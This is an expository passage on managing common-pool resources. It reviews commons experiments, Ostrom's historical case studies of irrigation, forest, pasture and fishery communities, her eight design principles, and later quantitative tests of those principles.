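In Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues' *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (2008), players could pay to replace open access with private plots on the screen, which the computer enforced imperfectly. About half paid. After trying private plots, groups earned more in the next round, when everyone returned to open access, but the earnings were less equal. Whether the players had chosen the plots or the experimenters had imposed them made no significant difference.

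Whether groups fine or talk first may matter too. In games where some players gain more from cooperation than others, groups with a history of fining are much less likely to reach an agreement once they can talk. A government that hopes to hand a fishery over to its users might do well to let them meet before it issues penalties.

### Forest users in Colombia

The economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran the Indiana game in schoolhouses in rural Colombia. Over 200 people who used local forests decided how many trees to harvest in the game, first without talking and then, in some groups, after a discussion. The results, published in 2000, showed that they behaved broadly as university students had. This finding matters because, unlike most laboratory players, they knew each other and faced the same problem in real life.

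In a second experiment, published the same year, Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis compared talk with a rule from outside. People in ten villages played ten rounds with neither. In five of the villages, they could then talk. In the other five, the experimenters announced that nobody was allowed to spend more than the best amount of time in the forest, and that each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in every round, which was low but realistic for a rural area with few officials. An inspected player who was over the limit lost money, and the other players did not hear about it.

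People under a rule imposed from outside took more from the forest than people who could talk to each other, although the rule specified the best amount and the talkers had to work it out themselves.

### Crowding out and other explanations

Many social scientists explain results like this one by crowding out, which means that a penalty or payment weakens the motives people already had. Villagers might limit what they take from a forest out of decency or because their neighbours do the same. Once an inspector imposes a limit and a fine, they may start to weigh only their own gain against the risk of being fined. If inspections are rare, that risk is a weaker reason to hold back than the ones it replaced, so they may take more.

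The Colombian comparison alone can't establish crowding out, because one group of villages had a rule and no talk, while the other had talk and no rule. Talk helps almost everywhere, so the villages without it would probably have done worse even if the rule had done no damage. A test of crowding out has to compare the rule with no rule, or a rule plus talk with talk alone.

Weak enforcement is another possible explanation. When the chance of inspection is 1 in 16, a fine has to be sixteen times the gain from cheating to deter a selfish person who is indifferent to risk. For the most profitable breach in the eight-user game, that would be nearly $10. Over ten rounds, a player would also have a 52% chance of never being inspected, and might conclude there was little to fear. Across the commons literature, fines from the experimenter strongly reduce harvests, while results for limits alone are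 more mixed.

The secrecy of the penalties may also have mattered. People who hold back only if others do the same need to know that cheats get caught. A villager who hadn't heard about the penalties would see only that the forest was still shrinking.

If fines crowd out goodwill, the damage should be easiest to see after the fines are removed. Cooperation does decline quickly when groups lose their sanctions, as Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues (2025) note in *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions*. But it would also decline if people had cooperated only to avoid the fine. The decline is evidence of crowding out only if people end up less cooperative than they would have been if they had never been fined.

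Governments and charities pay some landowners to leave trees standing, and critics fear that the landowners will stop caring about the trees when the money runs out. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) is a meta-analysis of village experiments in which 2,894 real resource users made 44,540 decisions. On average, the payments increased conservation, and after they ended, people did not conserve less than they had before the payments began.

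That average makes a general crowding-out effect unlikely, but particular villages may still have reacted badly. People may also react differently to a fine, which implies suspicion, than to a payment given in thanks for restraint. An official should probably worry less about whether a rule comes from outside than about whether inspections are frequent enough to make it credible and whether it stops the users from meeting.

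### Do people play the way they fish?

Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt compared how fishers played a shared-fund game with how they fished on an open-access lake in northeastern Brazil. In 2008 they reported that 87% of the fishers contributed in the first period of the game, and that contributions later levelled off. Fishers who gave more in the game used nets with larger mesh, which let young fish escape to grow and breed but reduce the owner's catch today. Fehr and Leibbrandt concluded that the game measured a concern for others that also affected how people fished.

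This link is valuable because few experimenters have such a good measure of what players do outside the game, but it is still a correlation. A fisher with savings could afford to be generous in the game and to let small fish go, without caring more about either than a poorer neighbour does.

The link doesn't always appear. In *Sociocultural heterogeneity in a common pool resource dilemma*, a study of two fishing villages, people from the village with the less sustainable fishing practices took less in the game. The paper suggests that economic life there had accustomed people to cooperating, which need not include sparing fish. The Brazilian comparison involved people who fished the same lake, whereas this one involved whole villages that differed in many other ways. Behavior in a game may therefore show which fishers within a community are more careful without showing which of two communities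 takes better care of its fish.

### Small stakes and short sessions

The sums in these games are small. In the 10-token version at Indiana, each player earned 25 cents a round more at the best total than in equilibrium, or $7.50 over 30 rounds. In the 25-token version, where the experimenters paid out half of what the computer showed, the difference was 13 cents a round, or less than $4 in all. Keeping a promise is easy when so little money is at stake. A farmer who keeps a promise in a drought may lose the year's crop, but the whole village also has much more to lose if nobody keeps it, so higher stakes could make people either more or less likely to keep their promises.

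Most players have also been students, and the players in the 2014 token experiment were 19 years old on average. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues point to experiments by Henrich and others in small societies around the world, where typical results were similar to those of students but differed much more from place to place. Student results are therefore a fair guide to the average but a poor one to any particular village. Village experiments avoid that problem but are still short. For example, frankincense harvesters in an Ethiopian experiment described in *Evaluating the Role of Social Capital* played 18 rounds.

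A session of an hour or two can't test whether an agreement outlasts the people who made it, or whether a feud over a fine lasts ten years. Almost all commons experiments also have fewer than ten players per group. Five of seven papers that varied group size found no significant effect, but none of the seven offers much guidance for a fishery with 300 boats. Randomized trials have since introduced community monitoring in real villages in six countries, which Purohit summarises in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, but these trials also follow people for a limited time.

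Experimenters also solve several problems that real users have to solve for themselves, such as finding out how much grass is left, keeping out the next village and getting an angry neighbour to pay a fine. In the experiments, outsiders cannot take tokens, and the computer counts the total correctly after every round and collects any fine that a player pays to impose. The players who earned 90% of the best rent only had to agree on a limit and be willing to punish.

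## Communities that have kept a commons going, and some that failed

Some communities have made and enforced their own limits on the use of shared resources for centuries. Ostrom (1990) studied grazing, forest and irrigation communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of their institutions had lasted more than 100 years and the oldest more than 1,000. She chose them because they had lasted, so they show that users can look after a resource, but they don't show how often users succeed. She also studied several cases in which users had failed.

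### Summer cows and winter hay

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, where the anthropologist Robert Netting did fieldwork. Families there own their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows, but they share the high summer pastures (the alp), the forests and the waste land. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles setting up an association to regulate all three. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to use the shared land.

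A regulation of 1517 said that no citizen could send more cows to the alp than he could feed during the winter, and Netting found the villagers still enforcing it. Winter hay comes mainly from each family's own meadows, so a farmer with hay for four cows cannot buy six in spring and fatten them on the common grass. The rule also saves the village from estimating how many cows the alp can feed. But the valley's hay is only a rough guide to that number, and if farmers grew more hay, they could send up more cows. Families with more meadow also get more of the common grass.

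The limit on cows is easy to enforce. Herdsmen look after all the cows on the alp, and somebody has to count them on arrival because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sent. A farmer therefore can't claim cheese for an extra cow without revealing that he exceeded the limit. A local official can fine anyone who does so, and he keeps half the fine.

The villagers use a similar method for wood. The forester marks the trees that are ready to cut, and teams of households fell them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles. A lottery then assigns the piles to households, so nobody gains by making one bigger than the rest. The village also requires cattle owners to work on the paths and huts, usually in proportion to the cows they send. According to Netting, the land has stayed productive for centuries. Reports of overgrazing are rare elsewhere in the Swiss Alps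 too, and some of them come from places where several villages used one alp without joint rules.

### Closed days on a Japanese mountain

The political scientist Margaret McKean estimates that Japanese villages managed about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867. About 3 million hectares remain in common. When Ostrom wrote, McKean had not found an example of a commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still held in common. McKean closely studied three villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka.

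Rights in these villages belonged to households, and a household could not split in two without the village's permission. A family with many children therefore got no more from the forest than a small one, so sharing the forest did not encourage large families, which was Hardin's worry.

The mountain was closed except on days that the village headman announced. For plentiful plants, he only had to wait until they had matured and seeded before opening the mountain, and people could then take as much as they liked. Winter fodder was scarcer. One village had each household send one adult, who waited for the temple bell and then cut grass in a line with the others. When the grass was dry, they tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

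A villager who went up the mountain before it opened could get the best thatch, or cut poles in time to support a crop of beans. But he was easy to catch, because most villages hired young men as detectives, who patrolled every day on horseback in pairs. The detectives didn't need to know how much anyone had taken, since anyone they met on a closed day was breaking the rules.

For an occasional offence, a detective would quietly demand cash or some sake. The villager also lost whatever he had cut, and had to pay the village to get his tools and horse back. Fines rose with the seriousness of the offence and fell if the offender readily made amends. In the worst cases, the village stopped dealing with the offender or banished him.

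A detective in Hirano caught thirty intruders, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables on the commons before opening day. They believed the headman had set the day too late to save the crop. The village still fined them, but it asked for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake.

Villages could also tolerate a good deal of cheating when they knew the reason for it. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one village sneaked onto the commons at night and cut trees larger than the rules allowed. The inspectors kept quiet because they thought the trouble would pass, and the cheats took only what they badly needed. In the village of Shiwa, by contrast, a single farmer who broke a dike during a drought could do serious harm, and the guards were as tempted as anybody else, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until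 the emergency was over.

### Taking turns at Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who took water from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals and what fines to charge. Some of the customs behind them dated from Muslim rule of the city, two centuries earlier.

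Eight main canals now carry water from the Turia River to 16,000 hectares, where more than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare. The right to water is attached to the land. When water is fairly low, as it usually is, the farmers along a channel open their gates in a fixed order. Each takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none, and a farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get water first, and officials decide how long each farmer may irrigate.

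The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself and can lose the job if he shares out the water unfairly. He employs guards called ditch-riders. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers and decide them at once. The syndic of the canal involved takes no part in the decision.

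The ditch-riders and the farmers waiting for their turns are likely to notice anyone who steals water to save his crop from drought. The best records of the penalties that followed come from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. Its books list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and other farmers started the rest. The accuser got a third of the fine and the syndic got the rest.

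About 42% of the offences, roughly 200 a year, involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal, so the recorded thefts amount to 0.8% of the opportunities. If the guards caught only one thief in four, the true rate would still be just over 3%. These rates probably overstate the farmers' honesty a little, since extra water would have been of little use to them on many of those occasions.

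The fines were only a few pennies, less than a crop was worth. But a guard who caught a thief at the gate also stopped the theft, which probably cost the thief much more than the fine. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again that year. Ostrom argues that a heavy fine on a desperate farmer who normally obeyed would have made him resentful and less willing to keep the rules.

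Other Spanish irrigators divide water differently. Farmers in Murcia and Orihuela get a fixed length of time at the canal. In Alicante they can buy time at a Sunday auction, which works because a dam built in 1594 lets them know roughly how much water an hour will bring. Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson, who left out the cost of the water and of running the canals, found that Alicante's farmers used their other resources, such as labour, most efficiently and Valencia's farmers least efficiently. All these systems have lasted for centuries, so an arrangement's survival doesn't show that it is the most productive one available.

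### Rebuilding a dam in the Philippines

The farmers of Ilocos Norte, in the northern Philippines, run irrigation societies called zanjeras, which Spanish priests mentioned as early as 1630. Many zanjeras began as a bargain between landless farmers and a landowner. The farmers built a canal to irrigate the owner's dry land. The owner kept the title, and the farmers could farm part of the land for as long as they kept the canal working.

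Each share in a zanjera gives its holder one vote, a duty to work and a plot in every section of the land, from the head of the canal to the tail. Every original shareholder therefore had some well-watered land and some that was likely to go dry. In a dry year they can leave the tail section without water, and each loses the same amount. The zanjera pays its officials with plots at the tail, which gives them a reason to get the water that far.

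Nine zanjeras share a dam 100 metres long on the Bacarra-Vintar River. They build it from bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, and in some years the river destroys it three or four times. Robert Siy found that the members did about 16,000 days of unpaid work in 1980, an average of 39 days each. They turned up for about 94% of the days they owed. Five of the nine zanjeras collected every fine for absence, and only one had much trouble collecting. Each work team builds its own section of the dam beside the others, so everyone can see which team has fallen behind.

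Zanjeras that contribute more labour and materials get more water. The three that contribute 48% of the total receive 55% of the water, and the three that contribute 22% receive 20%. Siy calculated that sending more water downstream would grow more rice. But the downstream zanjeras would then owe more work, which they might not be able to provide. When Siy asked members about their main irrigation problems, 65% named the yearly damage to the dam, and none complained about how they shared the water.

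### A lottery for fishing sites

In the early 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting over the best places to set their nets, sometimes violently. The port had about 100 fishers, and half of them belonged to a cooperative, which spent more than ten years trying out ways to allocate the sites.

Under the rules the cooperative settled on, the fishers list everyone with a licence each September, including non-members. They also list the named fishing sites, which are far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block the fish from reaching the next. Each boat draws a starting site by lot, then moves one site east every day from September to January and one site west every day from January to May. The fish migrate along the coast and back over the same months, so every boat gets an equal chance at them.

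A crew that goes to a good site out of turn will almost certainly find the rightful crew there already. Other fishers will support the rightful crew, because they would want the same support when their own turn at a good site comes. According to *Reflections on the commons*, there have been few such offences, and the fishers have settled them easily at the local coffeehouse.

Alanya's lottery determines who fishes where, but not how many people fish. Anyone with a licence can join it, and Turkey did not limit the number of licences. Ostrom therefore considered the arrangement fragile.

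### Stints on the English commons

Unlike Hardin's pasture, most English village commons were not open to all. The right to graze usually belonged to particular farms and cottages. In many places, a commoner could put out only as many animals as his holding could feed through the winter, much as at Törbel. Elsewhere villagers used stints, which were fixed numbers of animals for each holding. The manor court, which had local tenants on its jury, set the stints and fined people who exceeded them. An officer called the pinder could lock stray or surplus animals in the village pound until their owner paid.

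Hardin's herdsman decides for himself whether to add another cow. An English commoner with a stint, or grazing limit, of four cows would break a rule by adding a fifth. His neighbours had helped to make that rule, and they had reason to enforce it because an extra cow would leave less grass for their own animals. Farmers at Laxton, in Nottinghamshire, still work open fields under a manor court. A jury inspects the land each year and fines anyone who has ploughed too far into the shared strips.

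Stints did not always prevent overgrazing. Some courts set them too high, and others fined people for the same offences year after year, which suggests that the fines did not stop the offences. Some large upland commons had no stints at all. Labourers whose cottages carried no grazing right also gained little from the common fields. The English evidence contradicts Hardin's claim that a common must end in ruin, but it doesn't show that every village managed its grass well.

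In *Making the Commons Work* (Bromley, Feeny and colleagues, 1992), Bruce Campbell and Ricardo Godoy compare common fields in medieval England and the Andes. In both places, farmers grew crops on a field for part of the year and grazed animals on it for the rest. They needed enough animals to manure the field, but not so many that the feed ran out. Campbell and Godoy think the common fields may have disappeared in England and survived in the Andes because the two societies had different ways of preventing ecological damage.

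### Two Turkish fisheries without rules

Bodrum lies about 400 kilometres west of Alanya and had a successful coastal fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some Bodrum fishers to build larger trawlers, and rarely enforced the law that kept trawlers three miles from the shore. The trawlers did well at first, so other fishers bought them too. By 1983 about 400 fishers worked there with 100 small boats, 11 trawlers and 11 other large vessels. The total catch was about the same as before, but each boat caught much less, and the fleet cost more to run than it earned.

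A cooperative tried to mediate between the small boats and the trawlers, but it no longer existed by 1983. By then, six groups were competing for the same fish, including part-timers, spear-fishers and charter boats that fished to feed their passengers. Because the groups used different equipment, almost any limit would have helped one at another's expense.

The Bay of Izmir had 1,800 fishers, 700 small boats and a large city nearby that wanted fresh fish. The coast guard kept trawlers out of the bay, so trawling cannot explain the overcrowding. The two large cooperatives represented different groups of fishers, and the groups had no shared body in which to agree on rules. Ostrom attributes both failures to a combination of large numbers, conflicting interests and a government that provided no easy way to make an agreement binding.

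### Too many nets at Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, took turns at the best times and places to fish. They caught anchovies with nets half a mile long, which crews of at least eight men hauled onto the beach. The beach had room for two nets at a time, one on the harbour side and one on the rocky side. The harbour side gave the biggest catches, and the first haul of the day was usually the best. Each net had a place in a fixed order that gave every owner a turn at dawn on the harbour side and then one on the rocky side. During two years in the village, the anthropologist Paul Alexander never saw a dispute about the order.

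The rules did not stop people from adding nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a man who owned one share received 1/160 of the yearly catch. If he left it to two sons, each received 1/320. If one son instead took a share in a new net, each son received 1/168, which is nearly twice as much. The new net did not increase the total catch, so everyone else's share fell by about 5%. As with Hardin's herdsmen, one family gained while the loss was spread across the village.

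A 1933 law limited the village to the 32 nets it then had, but officials did not enforce it. After a new road and an ice factory opened up the market, the price of fish rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 the village had 71 nets. The government agreed to a limit of 77 in 1946, which slowed the increase. In the 1960s two local political leaders persuaded members of parliament to let their followers register 24 more.

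The other fishers found a way to keep the new nets out. One family owned shares in both net 84, the last of the old ones, and net 1. When net 84's turn came, the family left it on the beach and launched net 1 instead, which restarted the order before any new net could have a turn. In 1966 supporters of the new nets launched net 85 at the same moment as net 1, and the crews fought at sea. Armed police then stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

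By 1971 the village had about 100 nets, though 20 or 30 would have been enough, and the average net went into the water seven times that year. A net cost about three times an average household's yearly income and lasted about five years. Replacing 70 unnecessary nets at that rate would have cost the village as much each year as 42 average households earned. Gordon's fishermen wasted their rent on unneeded boats in the same way.

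### Water theft at Kirindi Oya

The Kirindi Oya project in Sri Lanka, completed under British rule in 1920, irrigates about 2,500 acres. The area gets at least 50 inches of rain a year, compared with about 10 in Valencia, but most of it falls within a few months. Rice farmers like to keep their fields flooded because the water kills the weeds. They pay little or nothing for water, and extra water does not harm their crop, so farmers near the head of the canal take far more than they need and those at the tail run short.

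Until 1958 an official called the *vel vidane* punished farmers who broke the water rules. The larger landowners strongly influenced who got the job, and some of the men who held it were lazy or biased. But the *vel vidane* received a share of the harvest, so he earned more when the water reached everybody's crops.

The government then replaced this post with an elected secretary, whose pay came from a fixed tax on each acre. The secretary had fewer powers and earned the same however badly the farmers shared the water. Some secretaries admitted that they regularly took farmers to court for not paying the tax, but not for stealing water. The chief engineer said, "there is no law now". The authorities had pursued none of 200 reports of water theft, and one illegal channel had irrigated about 80 acres for some fifteen years.

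Ostrom lists other reasons why farmers in large projects of this kind have trouble organising. The farmers are numerous, most are poor, and they have often arrived recently from different regions. Wealthier farmers can get water through political contacts, so they don't need to lead the others. The canals often lack working gates, which makes it difficult to cut off a farmer who steals water.

Another Sri Lankan project, at Gal Oya, suggests that farmers in this position can cooperate if somebody helps them to start. In the early 1980s a local research institute and Cornell University sent young graduates from farming families to live among the farmers. The graduates visited each farmer and brought together groups of 12 to 15 who shared a channel, to fix a broken gate or clear out the silt. They helped the groups to choose representatives only after that. In one area, Sinhalese and Tamil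 farmers cleared a channel that had not carried water to its end for about twenty years, and 1,000 more acres came into use. The government was repairing the canals at the same time, so the improvements were not all due to the groups. The project also struggled to keep its organisers, 95% of whom left for permanent jobs.

### From specific rules to design principles

Ostrom had first hoped to find specific rules that worked everywhere, but she found none. Households held the right to use the resource in Japan, as did citizens at Törbel and shareholders in the zanjeras, while at Valencia the right was attached to plots of land. Limits on use varied just as much. She came to think these differences partly explained the communities' success, because each rule suited its own place. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, adds that users rely on far more rules than policy writers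 recognise, and that some rules those writers recommend do not appear in user-run systems.

She then looked for more general features that the lasting systems shared, which she called design principles. The table gives the eight principles in plain words. The last column names the failed cases that lacked each one, according to Ostrom's comparison.

| Principle | How it changes users' incentives | Failed cases that lacked it |
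| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | People who hold back can expect to benefit later, because outsiders cannot take what they leave | Bodrum, Izmir, Mawelle |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more contribute more | Keeping the rules costs less, and work on upkeep earns a fair return | Bodrum, Izmir, Kirindi Oya |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Users can correct a bad rule instead of breaking it | All four |
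| 4. Users, or guards who answer to them, watch the resource and one another | Cheats expect to get caught, and others can obey without fear that they are the only ones | Bodrum, Izmir, Kirindi Oya |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences | A first offender has good reason to start obeying again, while a habitual one loses more each time | Bodrum, Izmir, Kirindi Oya |
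| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | People can put honest mistakes right, and nobody gains by twisting a rule | All four |
| 7. The government accepts the users' right to make rules | Cheats cannot escape a penalty by appealing to officials | Mawelle, Kirindi Oya (weak at Bodrum and Izmir) |
| 8. In larger systems, small groups handle local matters and join together for wider ones | Each group has to consider the others who share its water or fish | All four |

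None of the four failures had more than three of the principles. Mawelle had the most, with rules that suited its beach and members who watched one another, but these were not enough without a limit on the number of nets. At Kirindi Oya everybody knew which farmers had a right to water, but nothing limited how much they took. Ostrom knew how each case had ended when she made this comparison, so it could suggest the principles but not test them. In 1990 she called the list "quite speculative" and was not yet willing to say that any of the principles was necessary.

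Disputes over the meaning of a rule show why the sixth principle matters. Suppose each farmer must send one person for one day to clean the canal. If one family sends a child and nobody objects, other families will do the same, and soon nobody there will be strong enough to dig.

The seventh principle was the weak point at Port Lameron Harbour, a fishing community in Nova Scotia. Its 99 fishers had divided their waters into zones for different kinds of gear and kept outsiders away in years when fish were scarce, but federal officials treated the whole coast as open access. The officials froze the number of licences for herring nets without warning, then backed down after protests. Ostrom thought the local rules might not survive a single policy for the entire coast.

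The Mojave Desert, in California, illustrates Ostrom's eighth design principle. Groundwater users around Los Angeles had settled their rights one basin at a time. A Mojave water agency tried to use a single lawsuit to settle them for a vast region with fifteen basins, although people there disagreed even about which basins were running low. The agency suspended the case in 1974, and nobody had limited the pumping by the time Ostrom wrote.

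In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás proposed splitting three of the principles in two, because each combined conditions that a community could meet separately:

- Principle 1 becomes clear boundaries around the group of users (1A) and clear boundaries around the resource (1B).
- Principle 2 becomes rules that suit local social and environmental conditions (2A) and benefits in proportion to what each user contributes (2B).
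- Principle 4 becomes monitoring of the users (4A) and monitoring of the condition of the resource (4B).

The split makes it possible to describe several cases more exactly. Mawelle had a clearly defined beach but could not settle who could fish from it, so it met 1B but not 1A. The zanjeras largely meet 2B, since their water shares roughly match the work they do, but Siy's calculation suggests that these shares don't make the best use of the water. The split also separates monitoring users, as the ditch-riders at Valencia do with farmers, from monitoring the resource, as the forester at Törbel does with trees.

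Ostrom later accepted that the name "design principles" had confused many readers, who took the list for a blueprint. She had not meant that villagers had the principles in mind when they wrote their rules, or that an official could create a lasting institution by working through the list. She regarded every rule change as an experiment that may fail, because nobody can know in advance how it will work in a particular place. The Sunday auction at Alicante, for example, depends on the reservoir behind the dam. If Valencia had copied it before the Turia was dammed, its farmers would have been bidding for an hour of water without knowing how much would come.

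## Tests of Ostrom's principles across many communities

Testing Ostrom's eight design principles requires communities other than the ones she drew them from. For *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás gathered 91 studies published after *Governing the Commons*. Sixty of these discussed the principles by name, and the other 31 only described the features that the principles refer to.

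### What 91 studies reported

Cox and colleagues scored each study from 1 (strongly against the principles) to 5 (strongly in favour). Two people scored every study, and when they disagreed, the lower score counted. The average was 3.73, a little below 4, which meant moderate support. It differed little between fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. Loyalty to Ostrom's theory doesn't seem to explain the result, since the studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97 and those that discussed them averaged 3.60. Nine mainly theoretical papers were the least favourable group, averaging 2.33.

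To find out which principles matter, Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases, recording which features each community had and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term. The features came from the list that splits three of the principles in two, except for monitoring. There they recorded whether anybody checked on the users and the resource, and separately whether the people checking were users themselves or answered to the users. The table shows how many communities succeeded with and without each feature.

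| Feature | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear list of users | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Clear boundary around the resource | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
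| Somebody monitors | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Government accepts the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Small groups joined into larger ones | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

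Communities with each feature succeeded more often than those without it, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level for every feature except the one in the last row. Depending on the feature, 67% to 92% of cases fit Ostrom's theory, meaning that the community either had the feature and succeeded or lacked it and failed. The fit is best for accountable monitors. It is among the weaker ones for graduated sanctions, as seven communities failed despite having them and four succeeded without them. Cox and colleagues conclude that a principle makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

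The rows cover different numbers of communities because each row includes only those described in enough detail to judge. For benefits in proportion to contributions, that was 22 of the 77 communities.

Two forests in the hills of Nepal show why accountable monitors might matter. At Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid for two guards and checked their work. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to cut too much by the end of the study. But the Dhulikhel municipality had also banned all harvesting, although villagers had always gathered fallen twigs and leaf litter there, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the guards from the effect of the ban.

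### Which principles go together

Communities that have one of these features tend to have several, so a table that takes the features one at a time can credit one with the effect of another. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, therefore looked at combinations of features. They recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries). They also used a stricter definition of success, under which the resource must not have deteriorated and the users must not have had serious trouble with conflict or mistrust.

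By that definition, 39 communities succeeded and 30 did not. The successful ones had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, and the others had 4.3. Among communities with fewer than six features, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded.

To find the combinations, Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers describe each community with a list of yes-or-no answers and search for patterns that the successful ones share. The method needs complete lists, which they had for only 27 communities. They found four combinations that led to success. Each contained nine or ten of the eleven features, so the analysis gives little evidence about which features a community could do without.

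They then repeated the analysis for all 69 cases, once treating every missing answer as a no and once as a yes. The combinations changed a good deal, so they advise against treating any one of them as a recipe. Rules that suited local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions were the most consistent features, common in successful communities and rare in the others, whatever the resource. Graduated sanctions came next, but only when combined with those two.

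The irrigation communities of the Taos Valley, in New Mexico, meet both conditions. In good years each member gets water in proportion to the land he owns, which also determines how much he owes in upkeep. In a drought the communities change the shares so that everyone has enough to survive.

The result on local conditions warrants a little caution because coders know the outcome when they decide whether a rule suited its place. They may conclude that a fishery's rules didn't suit it because the fishery collapsed. The list of users is easier to judge independently of the outcome.

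Baggio and colleagues also found differences between resources. Accountable monitors seemed to matter more for canals and forests than for fisheries, and a clear list of users seemed to matter most where the resource moves. This makes sense, since a farmer short of water can look up the canal to see who has it, while a crew can't watch a whole fishing ground. The fishery evidence is thin, though. In 13 of the 20 fisheries, the coders could not tell whether the monitors answered to the users. Among the few fisheries with complete records, success required all eleven features, yet the pattern across all twenty suggested fisheries could succeed with fewer of them than irrigation systems could.

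Barnett (2016) reread the original case studies to pursue questions that the coding had left open. The results supported the main findings but showed how much information from a case study a coded answer can leave out.

### Patrols and the condition of forests

Researchers measure success differently in their case studies. The International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme, which Ostrom helped to found, reduces this problem by sending teams to many countries to collect the same information about forests and the people who use them. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom used its data on 178 user groups in 12 countries for *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005). Groups that regularly monitored their forests and punished rule-breakers had forests in better condition, whether or not they had a formal organisation, strong social ties or a heavy dependence on the forest.

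In 2008, Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal studied whether 152 forests in nine countries were regenerating or degrading. Regeneration was more likely where local enforcement was strong, even after they accounted for the size of the forest and of the group, and for how much people relied on the forest for subsistence or sale. It was also more likely in small and medium-sized forests with little commercial value. The effects of these other conditions depended on the level of enforcement.

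Neither result explains why some groups patrol more than others. In a 2010 study, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld examined that question among 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia. Members played a game in which two anonymous people could each put money into a joint fund. Each player stated how much they would give for every amount their partner might give. Those who would give more if their partner gave more counted as conditional cooperators.

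Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had more young trees per hectare. Their members also spent more time on patrol, and Rustagi and colleagues concluded that patrolling was one of the main ways conditional cooperators got others to cooperate. This fits Ostrom's idea that people watch their neighbours partly to learn whether it is safe to obey the rules themselves. The results don't show whether conditional cooperation came before the well-kept forests, since people who have lived beside such a forest for years may have learned to expect cooperation.

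The same doubt applies to every correlation between guarding and forest condition. Users may patrol because a healthy forest gives them more to protect, or hire guards because their forest is in poor condition. In the second case, a simple comparison will make guards look useless even when they help. Agrawal and Gautam Yadama found that forests in the Kumaon Himalaya were in better condition where villages employed a guard for more months of the year. But Agrawal and Chhatre later found that, among 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya, those with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers were hiring guards and imposing fines in response to damage.

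### Why the case studies may mislead

Cox and colleagues drew their studies from academic databases and from the library of Ostrom's own research centre at Indiana University. Researchers don't choose communities at random, and they seldom study groups that never managed to organise or that soon fell apart.

Researchers could create a false link between monitoring and success by preferring cases that make sense to them. Writing about more successes than failures wouldn't by itself do this, because it raises the success rate of communities both with and without monitors. Suppose that 100 villages have monitors and 100 don't, and that half of each group succeed, so monitors make no difference. Researchers write up every village that fits the theory, meaning the 50 successes with monitors and the 50 failures without them, but only one in five of the rest. The literature would then contain 60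 villages with monitors, of which 83% succeeded, and 60 without, of which 17% did. The corresponding figures in Cox and colleagues' table are 76% and 14%.

Commons researchers are surely less one-sided than that. Studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them at least as well as the others did, which suggests that authors weren't simply looking for what she had told them to find. But a researcher who has watched a fishery collapse will naturally write about the lack of a guard, and this milder bias could account for part of the gap.

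Turning a long text into yes-or-no answers is also hard. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* (Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues, 2016) describes how this was done for Baggio's analysis. Three people usually read each case separately, answered 57 questions about it and then agreed on joint answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce, agreement between their separate answers was above 0.65 on many questions; the usual minimum is 0.70. They agreed most about boundaries and least about whether small groups formed part of larger ones, where one team of three scored −0.27, worse than guessing.

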